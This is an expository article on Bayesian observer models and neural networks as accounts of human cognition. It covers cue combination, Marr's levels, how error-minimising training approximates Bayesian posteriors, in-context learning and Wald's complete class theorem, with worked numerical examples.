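# Bayesian observer models and neural networks as explanations of human cognition

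## Bayesian observers, neural networks and the three levels of analysis

A Bayesian observer model is a mathematical model of a person judging something from unreliable evidence. The modelled person combines a noisy measurement with prior expectations by Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, and then picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Griffiths (2024), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, lists motor control, speech perception, word learning, causal learning and intuitive physics among the applications of such models. A neural network, also called a connectionist model, is a system of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the error in the network's output. Modellers do not usually write a prior, or any other probability, into the network.

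Bayesian observers and neural networks can produce the same human behaviour. When a person looks at a small bar while gripping it between finger and thumb, their judgement of its height leans towards whichever sense is more reliable at that moment. A Bayesian observer's judgement leans the same way because this follows from the rules of probability. A network learns to do the same after training on many bars, using only examples and errors. If a network can reproduce the pattern with no probabilities written into it, the Bayesian account may describe a calculation that no mind performs. Alternatively, the two models may address different questions about the same behaviour, in which case neither displaces the other.

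### Prior, likelihood, posterior and cost

Bayesian models treat a probability as a degree of belief, an interpretation that goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the 18th century. The prior is the belief in a hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and the posterior is the belief after combining the two. For a hypothesis h and data d, Bayes' rule is

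P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

where the vertical bar means "given". The sum runs over every hypothesis under consideration and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Griffiths illustrates Bayes' rule with grey clouds seen through a window in summer. The day might turn out sunny, it might rain, or there might be a forest fire nearby. Suppose the priors are 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and the probability of grey clouds is 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.8 under either alternative. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.070 for sun, 0.224 for rain and 0.016 for fire. Dividing each by their total, 0.31, gives posteriors of about 0.23, 0.72 and 0.05. Fire explains the clouds as well as rain does, but its posterior is much lower because fires are rare. The prior captures every influence, apart from the data, that favours one hypothesis over another. In machine learning, these influences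 are called inductive bias.

To turn a posterior into a decision, the model needs a cost function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of response and true state of the world. The observer averages the penalties of each response over the posterior and chooses the response with the lowest average. For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, 5 for getting soaked without one, and 0 otherwise. If the posterior probability of rain is 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.8 with the umbrella and 1.0 without it, so the observer carries the umbrella even though it believes the day will probably stay dry. When the response is a number, such as a height or a distance, the usual penalty is the squared error, and the best response is then the mean of the posterior.

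Experimenters in the 1960s reported that people revise their beliefs in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes, but too slowly. Kahneman and Tversky showed in 1972 that people could be led to neglect base rates, which serve as priors, and called the results discouraging for anyone who saw humans as intuitive statisticians. Interest in Bayesian explanations revived in the late 1980s with the work of Roger Shepard and then John Anderson. They worked out the best solution to a problem that minds face all the time, such as generalising from one object to another, and compared ordinary behaviour with it instead of asking people to state probabilities. Most observer models use this method.

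### Building an observer model and fitting it to a person

*Bayesian models of perception and action* (Ma, Kording and Goldreich, 2022) divides Bayesian modelling into four steps. The modeller writes down how the world produces the observer's measurements, derives the observer's best response to each measurement, works out how often each response should occur, and fits the model to data. One of the book's exercises uses a real experiment on locating sounds. On each of 400 trials, a hidden source played a sound at one of five positions along a line (−6, −3, 0, 3 or 6), and a person reported its position on a 21-point scale.

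In the simplest model of this task, the observer expects positions to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation σₛ. The measurement is the true position plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate under squared error is then a compromise between the measurement x and the centre of the prior, which is 0 here:

estimate = w × x, with w = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σ²)

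If σₛ is 10 and σ is 3, w is about 0.92, and the estimates for a sound at −6 average −5.5. If the noise σ rises to 10, w falls to 0.5 and the average estimate moves to −3. A Bayesian observer is therefore biased towards what it expects, and the bias is stronger when the evidence is poor. This bias is useful because, averaged over the positions the observer expects, the estimates have a smaller squared error than the raw measurements.

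The experimenter sees the answers but not x, so the modeller has to compute response probabilities. The response distribution describes how answers scatter over many trials with the same sound. It is easy to confuse with the posterior, which describes the observer's uncertainty on one trial. In the example with σ at 3, the posterior has a standard deviation of 2.87 and the response distribution has one of 2.75. With very noisy measurements the two differ much more, because the posterior becomes as wide as the prior while the answers cluster around the prior's centre.

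Fitting the model means estimating σ and σₛ from the person's answers. For any pair of values, the model assigns a probability to each answer the person gave, and the product of these probabilities over the 400 trials measures how well the pair fits. In the exercise, the reader tries 150 values of each parameter, 22,500 pairs in all, and keeps the pair with the highest product. The fitted model is then compared with an observer with a flat prior, who simply reports the measurement, and a guesser who picks positions at random. The comparison penalises each extra adjustable parameter, because a more flexible model will nearly always fit somewhat better.

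An ideal observer performs as well as the available information allows and serves as a standard of comparison. A fitted observer need not be ideal and may hold a prior that does not match the world. Fitting the model is a way to find out what that prior is. For example, *Modelling time-order effects in haptic perception with a Bayesian dynamical framework* (2026) reports a prior, a level of sensory noise and a further error term for each participant in an experiment on touch. One participant's prior should have skewed the judgements, but the responses were symmetric. This participant's fitted sensory noise was very low, about 0.02, so the prior had little influence.

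Recovered parameter values still need careful interpretation. In that study, the model's behaviour depended more on particular combinations of parameters than on any single one. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) identifies a related difficulty with costs. Simulated people who kept responding too low might have had a low prior or a cost function that penalised overshooting more heavily, and in the fits a change in one could compensate for a change in the other. A good fit may therefore leave open which belief or preference produced the behaviour.

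### Combining sight and touch

The bar between finger and thumb gives a cleaner test because the modeller can measure nearly everything the prediction depends on. Suppose the visual estimate of the bar's height is 55 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the estimate from touch is 51 mm, with a standard deviation of 4 mm. Assume also that both senses are right on average, that their errors are independent and Gaussian, and that the prior is flat, meaning all heights are equally probable beforehand.

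With a flat prior the posterior is proportional to the product of the two likelihoods. For a true height s, that product is greatest where

(s − 55) / 4 + (s − 51) / 16 = 0

in which 4 and 16 are the variances, the squares of the standard deviations. The solution is s = 54.2 mm. The same answer comes from a weighted average in which each sense counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance:

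- weight of sight = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/16) = 0.8
- weight of touch = (1/16) / (1/4 + 1/16) = 0.2
- estimate = 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 51 = 54.2 mm
- variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1/16) = 3.2, a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm

The combined estimate is more precise than sight alone, even though touch is much less precise than sight. A plain average of the two would be 53 mm with a standard deviation of about 2.2 mm, which is less precise than ignoring touch. So the gain in precision depends on getting the weights roughly right. Ernst (2006) adds that having two senses also lets one stand in when the other fails.

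The prior has no effect on the estimate in this example, and the cost function has hardly any, because every ordinary symmetric penalty selects the same peak. Ma and colleagues conclude from such cases that the core of the Bayesian approach is reasoning with whole probability distributions rather than single best guesses.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested the rule on four people who did not know the purpose of the experiment. The participants saw a horizontal bar as a pattern of dots in depth, reflected in a mirror, while two force-feedback devices simulated the feel of the same bar on the index finger and thumb. The bar was 55 mm high on average. To make sight less reliable, the experimenters shifted the dots randomly in depth, with noise of 0, 67, 133 or 200 per cent of the 3 cm step between the bar and its background.

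They first tested each sense alone. Participants saw or felt two bars in succession, for one second each, and chose the taller. The discrimination threshold, a measure of the smallest height difference a person can reliably detect, was about 8.5 per cent of the bar's height for touch, or nearly 5 mm. For sight, it rose from 4 per cent with clean images to 20 per cent with the noisiest. Because thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, an ideal combiner would give sight a weight of about 0.82 with clean images and about 0.15 with the noisiest.

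The experimenters then made the visible and felt heights of one of the two bars on each trial differ by up to 6 mm, and participants again chose the taller bar. If a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems equal to an ordinary bar of 56.8 mm, sight must have a weight of 0.8. The weights Ernst and Banks measured this way were close to those predicted from the single-sense data, and they shifted from sight towards touch as the visual noise grew. Thresholds with both senses were also close to the predictions, and lower than with either sense alone. Because the noise level changed unpredictably between trials, participants must have set their weights within each one-second presentation. They received no feedback, and none noticed the conflicts.

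This is strong evidence of its kind because the single-sense measurements fixed the weights in advance. But the study had only four participants, and the conflicts between sight and touch never exceeded 11 per cent of the bar's height. Ernst and Banks expected that people might disregard one sense if the conflict were larger. Later work is mixed. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* cites two further studies of sight and touch that agree with the rule. In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, a preregistered replication, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) had 36 people locate sounds and lights. Precision improved as predicted, but people relied on sight more than its reliability justified. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, thirty people judged the weight of objects more precisely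 with sight and touch together than with the better sense alone, but less precisely than the ideal. Combining the senses seems to be a robust human habit, but doing so optimally seems less universal than the 2002 result might suggest.

### What a neural network is and how training changes it

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018, *Cognitive computational neuroscience*). A deep network has many layers of these units, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can. The network resembles the brain only loosely, because its units have only a small part of a biological neuron's abilities and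 do not produce electrical spikes.

All the network's abilities are stored in its weights, which usually start at random values. A single unit shows how training changes them. Its two inputs are the visual and felt heights of a bar, in millimetres relative to 50 mm, and its output is their weighted sum, with no nonlinear step. Both weights start at 0.5 in this example. If a bar looks 55 mm tall and feels 51 mm tall, the inputs are 5 and 1, so the output is 3. If the true height is 54 mm, the correct output is 4 and the error is 1. The training rule changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a small step size, here 0.01. The weight on sight becomes 0.55 and the weight on touch 0.51, so the same bar now gives an output of 3.26, which is closer to 4.

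This method, called gradient descent, moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. In a network with many layers, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, starting from the output and moving backwards. Training repeats the adjustment over many examples. If the bars vary widely in height and the noise is the same as in the worked example, the single unit settles close to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Minimizing the squared error leads to these weights even though the programmer never entered a variance.

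A unit with fixed weights could not do what Ernst and Banks's participants did, because the participants' weights changed from trial to trial with the quality of the image. To do this, a network needs more units and some input that varies with the visual noise. Larger networks are better at such tasks but much harder to understand. Ma and colleagues similarly note that using trained networks to explain how neurons might carry out Bayesian computation is a flexible approach, but the resulting network may be hard to interpret.

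### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr gave cognitive science its standard vocabulary for sorting such explanations in his book *Vision* (1982). He thought neuroscience had become preoccupied with the properties of individual cells. *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* explains that he wanted to give the search for mechanisms a better framework, not to end it. He compared the problem to understanding how birds fly, which nobody could do by studying feathers alone. We need aerodynamics to see why a wing has its shape, and only then do the feathers make sense.

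Marr distinguished three levels of analysis, and Boza reproduces the questions for each in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. At the computational level, the questions are what the goal of the computation is and why that goal is appropriate. At the algorithmic level, they are how the system represents its input and output, and what procedure it uses to turn one into the other. At the implementation level, the question is how that procedure is physically realised. For a bird, these levels correspond roughly to the aerodynamics of lift, the sequence of wing movements in take-off and landing, and the muscles, bones and feathers.

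For the bar, the computational problem is to estimate a height from two noisy signals with the smallest expected error, and the inverse-variance rule is its solution. Several algorithms could compute this solution. A brain could estimate the variance of each sense, work out the weights and take the weighted average. Ernst and Banks describe an alternative that never calculates a variance or a weight. It uses one population of neurons for sight and one for touch, and each neuron responds most to a particular height. The clearer the image, the sharper the peak of activity across the visual population. Multiplying the two patterns of activity point by point gives a combined pattern whose peak lies nearer to that of the sharper pattern, as it should under the inverse-variance rule. The implementation level consists of the cells and synapses that carry out the procedure, or the chips in a computer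 that runs it.

Researchers usually place Bayesian observer models at the computational level. Griffiths does so, and Ma and colleagues title one section of their textbook "Bayesian models are not mechanistic models". Neural networks usually go at the algorithmic and implementation levels, as candidate mechanisms for reaching the solutions that the Bayesian models describe. The claim that the two are compatible depends on this division.

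## Why training to reduce error produces Bayesian answers

Networks that learn only from their errors often give the same answers as a Bayesian observer because training is meant to find the function with the smallest average error on the training examples. For the two most common measures of error, that function gives Bayesian answers, with the mix of training examples acting as the prior. Real networks only approximate that function, sometimes badly.

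### Squared error leads to the posterior mean

Suppose a system receives a measurement x and has to estimate the stimulus s that produced it. Its estimate is f(x), where f can be any function. The goal is to minimize the average of (f(x) − s)² over all the pairs of stimulus and measurement that the world produces.

Sort the pairs into groups that share the same measurement. The function can give a different estimate for each group, so the best function is the one that does best within every group. Inside one group the estimate is a single number, a, while the stimuli vary around some mean, m. The average error in the group then splits into two parts:

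average of (a − s)² = (a − m)² + variance of s

The differences between s and m average to zero, so there is no third part. The choice of a does not affect the variance, and the first part is zero when a equals m. The best estimate is therefore the mean of the stimuli in the group.

That mean is the posterior mean. How often a stimulus appears in the group for x = 70 is proportional to how common the stimulus is (the prior) times how often it produces a measurement of 70 (the likelihood). Dividing by the size of the whole group gives Bayes' rule.

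For example, suppose stimuli follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and measurement noise has standard deviation 5. A Bayesian observer who knows this gives the measurement a weight of 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. If the measurement is 70, the observer answers 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66.

Now suppose someone who knows neither the prior nor the noise collects many pairs of stimulus and measurement, and fits a straight line that predicts the stimulus from the measurement. The least-squares slope is the covariance of stimulus and measurement divided by the variance of the measurements. The noise is independent of the stimulus, so the covariance equals the variance of the stimuli, 100. The variance of the measurements is 100 + 25 = 125, so the slope is 100/125 = 0.8. The line is 10 + 0.8x, which gives 66 for a measurement of 70. The line's average squared error is 20, compared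 with 25 for the raw measurement.

The fitted line matches the Bayesian observer because the training set supplies the prior. If the training stimuli had a mean of 80 instead, the line would give 72 for the same measurement. If they had a mean of 50 but a standard deviation of only 5, the slope would be 0.5 and the estimate 60.

The choice of error measure acts as the observer's cost function. Training on absolute error, for instance, produces the median of the posterior instead of its mean. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to maximize only its average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes altered training objectives that make artificial agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity, as people are.

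### Cross-entropy leads to the posterior predictive

Many networks output probabilities instead of a single estimate. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The usual penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 if q was 0.9 and 2.30 if q was 0.1. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy.

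Take all the cases in which the network has received the same evidence c, and let p(y) be the proportion of them in which the outcome is y. The average penalty in these cases is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same. The network with the lowest penalty therefore outputs the true proportions. If a hidden cause θ, such as the bias of a coin, lies behind each case, these proportions are

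p(y | c) = Σ P(y | θ, c) × P(θ | c)

where the sum runs over all possible causes. This is the posterior predictive: the probability of the next observation, averaged over all hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability.

Suppose, for example, that the training set contains 1,000 sequences of tosses from a fair coin and 1,000 from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, with no labels identifying the coin. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives the biased coin a posterior probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25), or about 0.76. The probability of a third head is then 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5, or about 0.81. Counting sequences gives the same answer. On average, 1,060 of the 2,000 sequences start with two heads (810 biased, 250 fair), and 854 of those continue with a third, a proportion of about 0.81.

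Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, say the key insight behind their theory is that sampling a coin and then tossing it produces sequences whose continuations already follow the posterior predictive distribution. A network can therefore learn to predict the continuations without computing the sum over coins.

### Learning from many tasks

Each coin in this example is a small task, and the network has to identify the coin from a few tosses. Training on many related tasks so that a system learns new ones quickly is called meta-learning. Ortega and colleagues studied meta-learning in networks with a memory. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it stores everything it learns about the current coin in its memory.

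*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have a known Bayesian solution. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation in a sequence, such as a coin toss or a draw from a Gaussian distribution. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it had to balance trying both machines against using the one that seemed better. The researchers trained ten networks per task on episodes of 20 steps and compared them with the exact solution. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones, and on the slot machines they earned almost the same reward. These measures don't show whether the networks also resembled the Bayesian solution internally.

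This method can also replace Bayesian calculations that are too slow to do directly. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which learn entirely from artificial data. The modeller writes a program that samples datasets from a chosen prior. The network trains on a fresh dataset each time, predicting hidden answers from the remaining data. It can then make predictions for a real dataset in one pass, with no further training. The paper proved that the training loss equals the average divergence between the network's predictions and the exact posterior predictive, plus a constant.

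This is a form of amortised inference, in which a network is trained to output an approximate Bayesian answer directly instead of calculating a new posterior for each case. Müller and colleagues tested it on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. Where an exact answer existed, the network's averages and confidence intervals nearly matched it. In a harder version with no exact formula, the network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard approximations, and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), researchers have since applied such networks to data in tables, causal inference and the search for good experimental settings.

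### When the result fails

Both derivations describe the best possible function. A trained network will come close to it only if there is enough data, the network can represent the function, training finds it, and the test cases resemble the training cases.

Too little data makes even the straight line unreliable. With 100 pairs, the fitted slope in the example would typically miss 0.8 by about 0.04, and with 10,000 by about 0.004. A large network is far more flexible than a line, so it can fit the noise in a small training set almost perfectly, which makes its answers on new cases worse.

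A system with too little capacity can miss the Bayesian answer however much data it has. Suppose the stimuli are always either 40 or 60, equally often, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 5. The mean and standard deviation of the stimuli are the same as before, so the best straight line is also the same. At a measurement of 55, the line gives 54. But a stimulus of 60 is about 55 times as probable as one of 40, so the posterior mean is 59.6. The Bayesian answer is now an S-shaped curve, which only a system more flexible than a straight line could learn.

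A network's design matters as well as its size. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compared several designs on tasks with a known posterior. In one task, the network is shown a one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols with 20 others, one pair at a time, and should give equal probability to every partner not yet used. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, too many to memorise. A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, came very close to the exact probabilities. A plain layered network of similar size had errors orders of magnitude larger. In another task, networks had to recall which of 16 targets belonged to a given cue. The transformer was always right, while an LSTM, an older design with a memory of fixed size, scored 0.5 per cent, no better than chance.

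Limited capacity may also help explain human errors. In *Bayesian models and neural networks*, Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe a network with only two hidden units (those between input and output) that learned to approximate posteriors. It did much better on problems whose answers resembled those in its training than on unfamiliar ones, whereas a general-purpose calculator for Bayes' rule would handle both equally well. People, similarly, reason better about probabilities when the numbers are believable.

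Training can also end before the network reaches the best function. Suppose the slope in the stimulus example starts at 0 and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the best slope. After ten steps the slope is 0.52, and the estimate for 70 is 60.4. Mikulik and colleagues found that their networks did not improve evenly during training, so a half-trained network could be close to the Bayesian answer at some points of an episode and far from it at others.

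Test cases that differ from training cases are probably the most serious problem in practice. If the measurement noise doubles to 10 after training, the correct weight falls to 0.5 and the Bayesian answer to 60, but the fitted line still gives 66. Ortega and colleagues warn particularly about sequences longer than those in training. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a milder failure of this kind. A transformer stayed very close to the exact Bayesian estimate for its training distribution. On longer sequences, it behaved as if it had raised the likelihood to some power, which changes how much the data count relative to the prior.

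### How many tasks does the network need?

If an experimenter draws 1,000 training tasks from a continuous range, the prior in the training set includes only those tasks. The function with the lowest training error should therefore treat every other task as impossible.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether transformers do this. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The network received up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and a target. To produce the target, each input was multiplied by its corresponding hidden number, and the results were added together with some noise. The network had to predict each target from its inputs and the earlier examples, without any change to the network's weights, which is called in-context learning.

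The researchers compared the network with two Bayesian estimators:

- The first assumes that only the training tasks exist. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. No function can have a lower expected error on the training tasks.
- The second assumes that tasks can come from anywhere in the Gaussian distribution. It is the same as ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large values, and it is the best possible estimator for new tasks.

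With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the first estimator, optimally on tasks it had trained on and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks brought the network closer to the first estimator if the number of tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples brought it closer to ridge regression, even though this kept its training error above the minimum.

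Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network simply had a blurred memory of its training tasks. They replaced each task in the first estimator with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this modified estimator. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold, and making a small network larger raised it.

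Ridge regression is also a Bayesian answer, with a Gaussian prior. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it does not follow the prior in the training set. Their experiment shows that the training set alone does not always determine the prior. The network's own inductive bias determined how it generalised between the training tasks. It generalised correctly in this experiment, and the result held for a second, non-Gaussian distribution of tasks, but the derivations do not guarantee this for every network and every kind of task.

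Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to explain the switch in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They found the same two kinds of behaviour in linear regression, a classification task and a task of guessing the contents of urns. They propose that training trades accuracy against complexity. Memorising the tasks gives a lower training error but requires a more complex solution as the number of tasks grows. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network first generalises, then switches to memorising after longer training. A model with three adjustable parameters predicted the networks' outputs throughout training almost perfectly, without access to their weights.

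Wurgaft and colleagues also found that the time before this return to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Networks above the threshold in the earlier study might therefore return to memorising after a very long delay, rather than never. Raventós and colleagues trained some networks four times longer and saw no return to memorising above the threshold, but they acknowledge that no experiment can train forever.

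Other studies agree that the number of training tasks matters, but so do other factors. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a mathematical model trained on 10 tasks got worse at new ones as training went on, while the same model trained on 100 tasks kept improving. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) notes that the limits of a network's design could reverse which solution prevails when there are many tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found both behaviours in a single small transformer. For sequences from familiar tasks, it used Bayesian inference over the training tasks. For unfamiliar tasks, it could often extrapolate from the sequence's own statistics, but only if it had trained on enough different tasks.

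### Priors on the weights

Bayes' rule also enters neural networks in a different way, through their weights. One can treat the weights as unknown quantities and give them a prior. Suppose each weight w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ_w², and the errors are Gaussian with variance σₑ². Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

log posterior = −Σ error² / (2σₑ²) − Σ w² / (2σ_w²) + constant

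Multiplying by −2σₑ² shows that the most probable weights are those that minimise

Σ error² + (σₑ² / σ_w²) × Σ w²

The first term is the ordinary squared error and the second is a penalty on large weights. At each step of gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion, in addition to the usual correction. Engineers had already invented this procedure for practical reasons and called it weight decay. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant explain that it has the same effect as assuming a Gaussian prior on the weights.

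Stopping training early has a similar effect, because weights that start near zero have less time to move away from it. In special cases, such as linear regression, early stopping is exactly equivalent to a Gaussian prior that widens with each training step.

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) uses this equivalence to interpret another kind of meta-learning. In this method, the network adjusts its weights for each new task, but only by one or a few steps of gradient descent. Meta-learning chooses starting weights from which these few steps work well across many tasks. Since the weights cannot move far, the starting point acts as the mean of a prior, which the method learns from the tasks. For linear regression with squared error, the few steps give exactly the most probable weights under that prior. In a nonlinear network, they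 still favour weights near the starting point, but the result need not be the most probable weights under any prior one could write down beforehand.

A prior on weights and a prior on stimuli concern different unknowns. In the line-fitting example, the slope is a weight and the stimulus is a hidden variable of the task. Suppose the slope has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 0.04, and the variance of the errors is 20. With ten typical pairs, this prior pulls the slope down from 0.8 to 0.57, and the estimate for a measurement of 70 drops to 61.4. With 1,000 pairs, the slope is 0.797 and the estimate is 65.9. By then the prior on the slope has almost no influence, but the prior on the stimuli is as strong as before and still pulls the estimate from 70 to about 66.

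Bayesian observer models describe a person's uncertainty about the second kind of unknown, such as the height of a bar or the position of a sound. Agarwal and colleagues state that their results concern a posterior over the hidden variables of a task, not over weights. Weight decay finds only the single most probable set of weights, not a full posterior over them. The resemblance between training and inference about weights is therefore weak evidence that the trained network handles uncertainty about the world in a Bayesian way. The two derivations at the start of this section are much more relevant to that claim.

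### Wald's complete class theorem

A theorem proved by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s gives a more general reason to expect Bayesian behaviour from any good decision-maker, whether or not it learned from examples. A decision rule specifies a response to every possible observation. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state of the world and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Wald's complete class theorem states that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is the Bayesian rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules.

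The umbrella example, with its costs of 1 for a needless umbrella and 5 for a soaking, shows how this works. Suppose there is also a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, in wet and dry weather alike. There are four possible rules:

| Rule | Expected cost if dry | Expected cost if it rains | Best when the prior probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never carry the umbrella | 0 | 5 | below about 0.05 |
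| Follow the forecast | 0.2 | 1 | between about 0.05 and 0.44 |
| Always carry it | 1 | 0 | above about 0.44 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 0.8 | 4 | never |

Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite because it has a lower loss in both kinds of weather. None of the three rules other than doing the opposite dominates another, and each of the three is the best choice for some prior.

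The general proof is geometric. Each rule is a point on a graph, with its loss in dry weather on one axis and its loss in rain on the other. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between the points. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this area, so a straight line can touch the area there with no part of the area below it. The line's slope corresponds to a ratio of prior probabilities, and for that prior no rule has a lower average loss than the admissible rule. With more than two states of the world, a flat surface replaces the line.

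When there are infinitely many states or responses, the proof needs further conditions. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes Wald's original conditions as quite strong, and *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) notes that the statistician Lucien Le Cam later relaxed several of them. Limits of Bayesian rules become necessary because some sensible rules, such as reporting the raw measurement, are not Bayesian for any ordinary prior. That rule gives the measurement a weight of exactly 1, while the weight under a Gaussian prior approaches 1 as the prior widens but never reaches it.

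*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out that the converse of the theorem can fail, because a Bayesian rule can be inadmissible. If the prior gives some state a probability of zero, the rule can respond badly in that state without changing its average loss.

The same theorem that makes Bayesian behaviour look almost inevitable also makes "Bayesian for some prior" a weak claim. Suppose people measure a stimulus with noise of standard deviation 5 and estimate it by giving the measurement a weight w and the value 50 a weight 1 − w. For any w between 0 and 1, a Gaussian prior with mean 50 and variance 25w / (1 − w) makes their answers optimal. The prior's standard deviation is 5 for a person with a weight of 0.5, and 10 for one with a weight of 0.8. A weight of 1.2 would not be optimal for any prior, because the expected squared error would be at least 36 for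 every stimulus, compared with 25 for the raw measurement. If the modeller can also choose the cost function, even fewer patterns of behaviour are ruled out.

It is a much stronger claim that a person or network is Bayesian for one particular prior, such as the actual distribution of stimuli in the environment. This claim is false if the weight is 0.5 when the Bayesian weight for the actual stimuli and noise is 0.8.

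## The argument that network success leaves Bayesian accounts standing

Because trained networks often come close to Bayesian answers, the two kinds of model can predict the same behaviour. Some researchers infer that the success of neural networks takes nothing away from Bayesian accounts of the mind. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths has defended this view with different groups of co-authors since 2010. The argument has four premises:

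1. A Bayesian model of cognition describes a problem that people face and the ideal solution to it.
2. A neural network model describes the procedure people use to reach a solution, or the physical mechanism behind that procedure.
3. These descriptions conflict only if the procedure fails to come reasonably close to the ideal solution.
4. Trained neural networks do come reasonably close to Bayesian solutions.

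If all four are true, people might solve a problem with something like a neural network while a Bayesian model correctly describes that problem. In the study of memory, for instance, one theory could state the best policy for keeping and discarding information, another could describe the steps of recall, and a third could describe a circuit of neurons. All of these theories could be correct.

Premise 1 is a definition. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) explained in *Probabilistic models of cognition* that a Bayesian explanation does not require people to represent hypotheses or probabilities explicitly, or to use Bayes' rule when they reason. Critics who object that Bayesian calculations are too demanding for a brain are therefore attacking a stronger claim, the explicit-Bayes hypothesis that the mental procedure itself applies Bayes' rule.

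Premise 2 is a generalisation about how researchers use networks rather than a definition, and it has exceptions. Premise 3 follows from Marr's distinction between levels, provided someone specifies how close is close enough. Premise 4 is empirical, although mathematics supports part of it.

The bar held between finger and thumb shows how a mechanism could conflict with the Bayesian rule. With a clear image, the best weights are 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch. A mechanism with those weights permanently fixed matches the ideal as long as the image stays clear. If the image gets so noisy that the standard deviation of the visual estimate rises from 2 mm to 8 mm, while touch stays at 4 mm, the best weights become 0.2 for sight and 0.8 for touch. The ideal estimate then has a standard deviation of about 3.6 mm, while the fixed mechanism's is about 6.4 mm, which is worse than touch alone. The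 fixed mechanism and the Bayesian rule therefore cannot both be right about the same person over the whole range of images. Ernst and Banks's participants shifted their weights as the image got worse, so the fixed mechanism is wrong for them.

The mathematics of squared error and cross-entropy supports premise 4, as do experiments such as those of Mikulik and colleagues, whose networks nearly matched the exact Bayesian solution. But these experiments compare a network with the Bayesian solution to the network's own training tasks. The argument also requires that the mechanism in people's heads approximate the particular Bayesian model that psychologists have proposed for people. Results about networks make this more plausible but do not establish it. Defenders can also attribute a person's departures from the ideal to limited time or memory, which leaves them open to the objection that nothing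 could refute a Bayesian model.

Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, show concretely how the levels could fit together. Their network learns probabilities only from whether events happen. On a rainy August day, for example, it receives a 1 for August and rain, and a 0 for August and sun and for August and snow. Minimising the squared error brings the output for each combination close to the proportion of times it occurred. The network starts with few hidden units and adds more as needed. The error can never reach zero if the same input sometimes goes with a 1 and sometimes with a 0, so training stops when the error no longer falls by much.

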